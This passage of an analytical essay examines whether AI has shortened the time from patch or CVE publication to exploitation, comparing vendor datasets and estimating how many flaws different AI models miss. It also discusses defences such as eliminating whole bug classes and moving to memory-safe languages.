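| Mandiant's mean | Patch | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked, including zero-days | 63 days in 2018–19, −7 in 2025 |
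| VulnCheck's share | CVE record | All flaws with first evidence of attack in the period, however old | 24%, 29%, then 23% |
| VulnCheck's median | CVE record | The same | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues' median | CVE record | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

A mean and a median can give very different impressions of the same attacks. Imagine ten flaws. Attackers first use nine of them two days after the patch and the tenth 88 days before it. The mean is

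(9 × 2 − 88) / 10 = −7 days,

although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. The median is 2 days.

The mean also depends on the share of zero-days in the sample. They made up about 62% of Mandiant's sample for 2021 and 2022 and 70% for 2023, when it contained 138 flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Suppose attackers use zero-days an average of 30 days before the patch and n-days an average of 60 days after it. Raising the share of zero-days from 62% to 70% would then lower the mean from about 4 days to −3, without any attacker working faster. The share could rise because defenders detect more zero-days or because attackers use more of them. A rising share doesn't explain the whole trend, since the share barely changed while the mean fell from 44 days to 32. The date of the first attack is also often unpublished, or known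 only to the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine.

VulnCheck's list is much broader. A third of the flaws it added in the first half of 2026 were in website management systems, mostly in WordPress add-ons. By contrast, the three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often in 2025 were zero-days in large companies' servers. The detailed counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help explain how its median could fall while its other measure improved.

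| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE record | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share that attackers used within about a month was almost the same in both periods, 38% and 39%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old when attackers first used them.

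The second row is more worrying because in only six months attackers began using 75 flaws between one day and a month after publication, nearly as many as in all of 2025. If AI were helping attackers turn published flaws into exploits, the effect should appear here first. However, when Garrity grouped flaws by the date of their CVE record, attackers had used about 200 within 31 days, in line with 2024 and 2025. Changes in what VulnCheck monitors could also affect a number this small.

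Rapid7 (2026), a security company, got a different result by counting only new flaws with high severity scores. It found that the number under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. It also reported that the median time for a flaw to be listed in CISA's catalogue fell. Lbath and colleagues saw no trend in the same catalogue, but they had excluded flaws that CISA took more than 90 days to list, which would hide any speeding up of slower attacks.

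None of this makes Mandiant's figure wrong. The figure is a good reason not to rely on patches alone, since no patch can stop an attack that comes before it, but it is poor evidence about AI. The mean had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. The latest figure is for 2025, before Mythos Preview. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

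### Are defenders coping, or are attackers not trying?

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady times. One is that defenders may have absorbed more findings without slowing down. The other is that attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. According to the survey, the records can't distinguish between these explanations.

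The time to a fix depends on vendors, and the first explanation works fairly well for large companies with paid security staff but badly for outside maintainers with thousands of unfixed reports. The time to a first attack depends mostly on attackers. Even if most users install a patch on the first day, some won't, and CISA needs evidence of only one successful attack to list a flaw. Good patching therefore reduces the number of victims far more than it delays the first attack. The lack of change in attack times is mainly evidence about attackers, or about how well anyone detects them.

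Investigators' findings from 2026 support this. Recorded Future (2026), which sells threat intelligence, found that AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year were more visible but "mostly additive to established intrusion tradecraft". Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributed a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. Garrity could attribute 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity concluded that AI bug finding had been overhyped relative to the evidence and that its impact was "real but modest".

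We can learn little from that 1.3% about attackers who use AI themselves, because it covers only flaws that somebody found with AI and then reported. An attacker who finds a zero-day with AI does not report it, and when defenders eventually notice the attack, the record will not show that AI was involved.

CISA's catalogue and VulnCheck's list also count flaws, not attacks, so neither total changes if criminals use AI agents to break into ten thousand shops through a flaw that is already listed. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report of agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. Attacks of that kind could increase greatly without raising any measure in this comparison.

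The figures may also end too early to include attacks developed with newer models. Lbath and colleagues' attack data for 2026 cover only records published up to mid-July, a month before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. In a later test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each came out. Mythos Preview had already turned public browser patches into exploits within hours, but attackers who wanted to do the same with a model of their own had little opportunity before the data ended.

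### Will the bugs run out?

Heather Adkins of Google, who had co-written the October 2025 warning about AI hacking, posted a conceptual graph in August 2026 forecasting that the surge would be temporary. As Lbath and colleagues describe the idea, AI will sweep through existing code and discoveries will then decline. The survey includes a scenario for such a decline, based on what happened after earlier innovations such as fuzzing, in which discoveries halve every 10 to 24 months after the peak. If the number of new CVE records fell at that rate from October's level, it would take between 20 months and four years to return to its January 2026 level.

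There was no sign of a peak by October. The old bugs don't show whether the backlog is finite either, because a better tool would find a burst of old flaws on its first search in both cases. Evidence of a finite backlog would appear only later, when repeated searches of the same code began to find fewer flaws.

Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, thought it was wrong to wait for the surge, which practitioners call the "vulnpocalypse", to end. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, by Gaynor, argued that teams who repair flaws one at a time will fall behind, or will keep up only by giving up all their other work. Many vulnerabilities have the same cause, so it is better to make that type of mistake impossible.

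Gaynor had once helped a team whose program built every database query by joining pieces of text, which let an attacker type a command where the program expected a name. The program had thousands of these flaws. The team wrote one function that kept commands and user input apart, converted every query to use it, and added an automatic check that rejected any code that didn't. The work took a week or two and stopped the flaws from coming back. Gaynor argued that even overwhelmed teams should make time for such projects by accepting slower fixes for individual bugs.

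Lbath and colleagues rate memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors automatically, as one of the best-supported defences. After Google began writing new Android code in them, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Converting old code is much harder. AI had so far translated programs of only a few thousand lines, while the Linux kernel has about 40 million. Logic flaws are also less uniform than Gaynor's database queries. But removing a whole class of bugs helps however many bugs there are, because it reduces the total and prevents new ones. Fixing bugs individually makes a noticeable difference only if they are sparse, or if defenders find the same ones as attackers.

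In November 2026 the security vendor Echo tested how often different models find the same flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects with the same harness. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

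Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals live in an area. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ bugs out of N, they should have about n₁n₂/N in common. Turning this around, with m as the number in common,

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Echo's models made 143 distinct findings between them (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), or about 47.7 each, and an average pair had 7.7 in common. That gives

N ≈ 47.7 × 47.7 / 7.7 ≈ 300.

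By this estimate, the three models together missed about 180 issues. A defender who fixed everything one model found would, on average, have removed only 16% of the issues another model found. This weakens the hope that defenders with access to the same AI tools as attackers would find the same bugs. Yuval Saggie of Echo likewise concluded that a defender using one model might never see the flaw an attacker finds with another.

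The estimate is rough, and the low overlap doesn't prove that bugs are plentiful. The most important missing figure is the overlap between two runs of the same model. In Heelan's 2025 experiment, o3 found a known flaw in only 8 of 100 runs, so if one run found it, a second would usually have missed it. Echo's models may have differed mostly by chance, in which case repeated runs would bring their lists closer together. Repeating the search would not cost much, since one search with all three models cost about $355.

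Some of the 121 issues may also not be real vulnerabilities. Different models are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so any remaining false reports would lower the overlap and inflate the estimate. The models had rated 45% of the issues high or critical, and only 26% kept such a rating after checking. But if some bugs are much easier to find than others, the models will tend to find the same easy ones, and the formula will underestimate how many hard ones remain. Three projects are too few to show which effect is larger.

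People who receive bug reports often see far more overlap. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who helps maintain the programming language Go, called many bugs "shallow" to language models. Valsorda thinks a maintainer can safely ban someone who sends a bad report, because someone else will soon use a model to send a better one about the same flaw. Almost a third of XBOW's genuine reports were duplicates, and three parties found the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

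Both observations can be right if a program has some shallow bugs that nearly every model finds and many deeper ones that each model finds only occasionally. Adkins's forecast could then come true for the shallow bugs, which defenders can eliminate by running the same tools as everyone else and fixing what they find. The deeper bugs would last much longer, and each new generation of models would make some of them easy to find.
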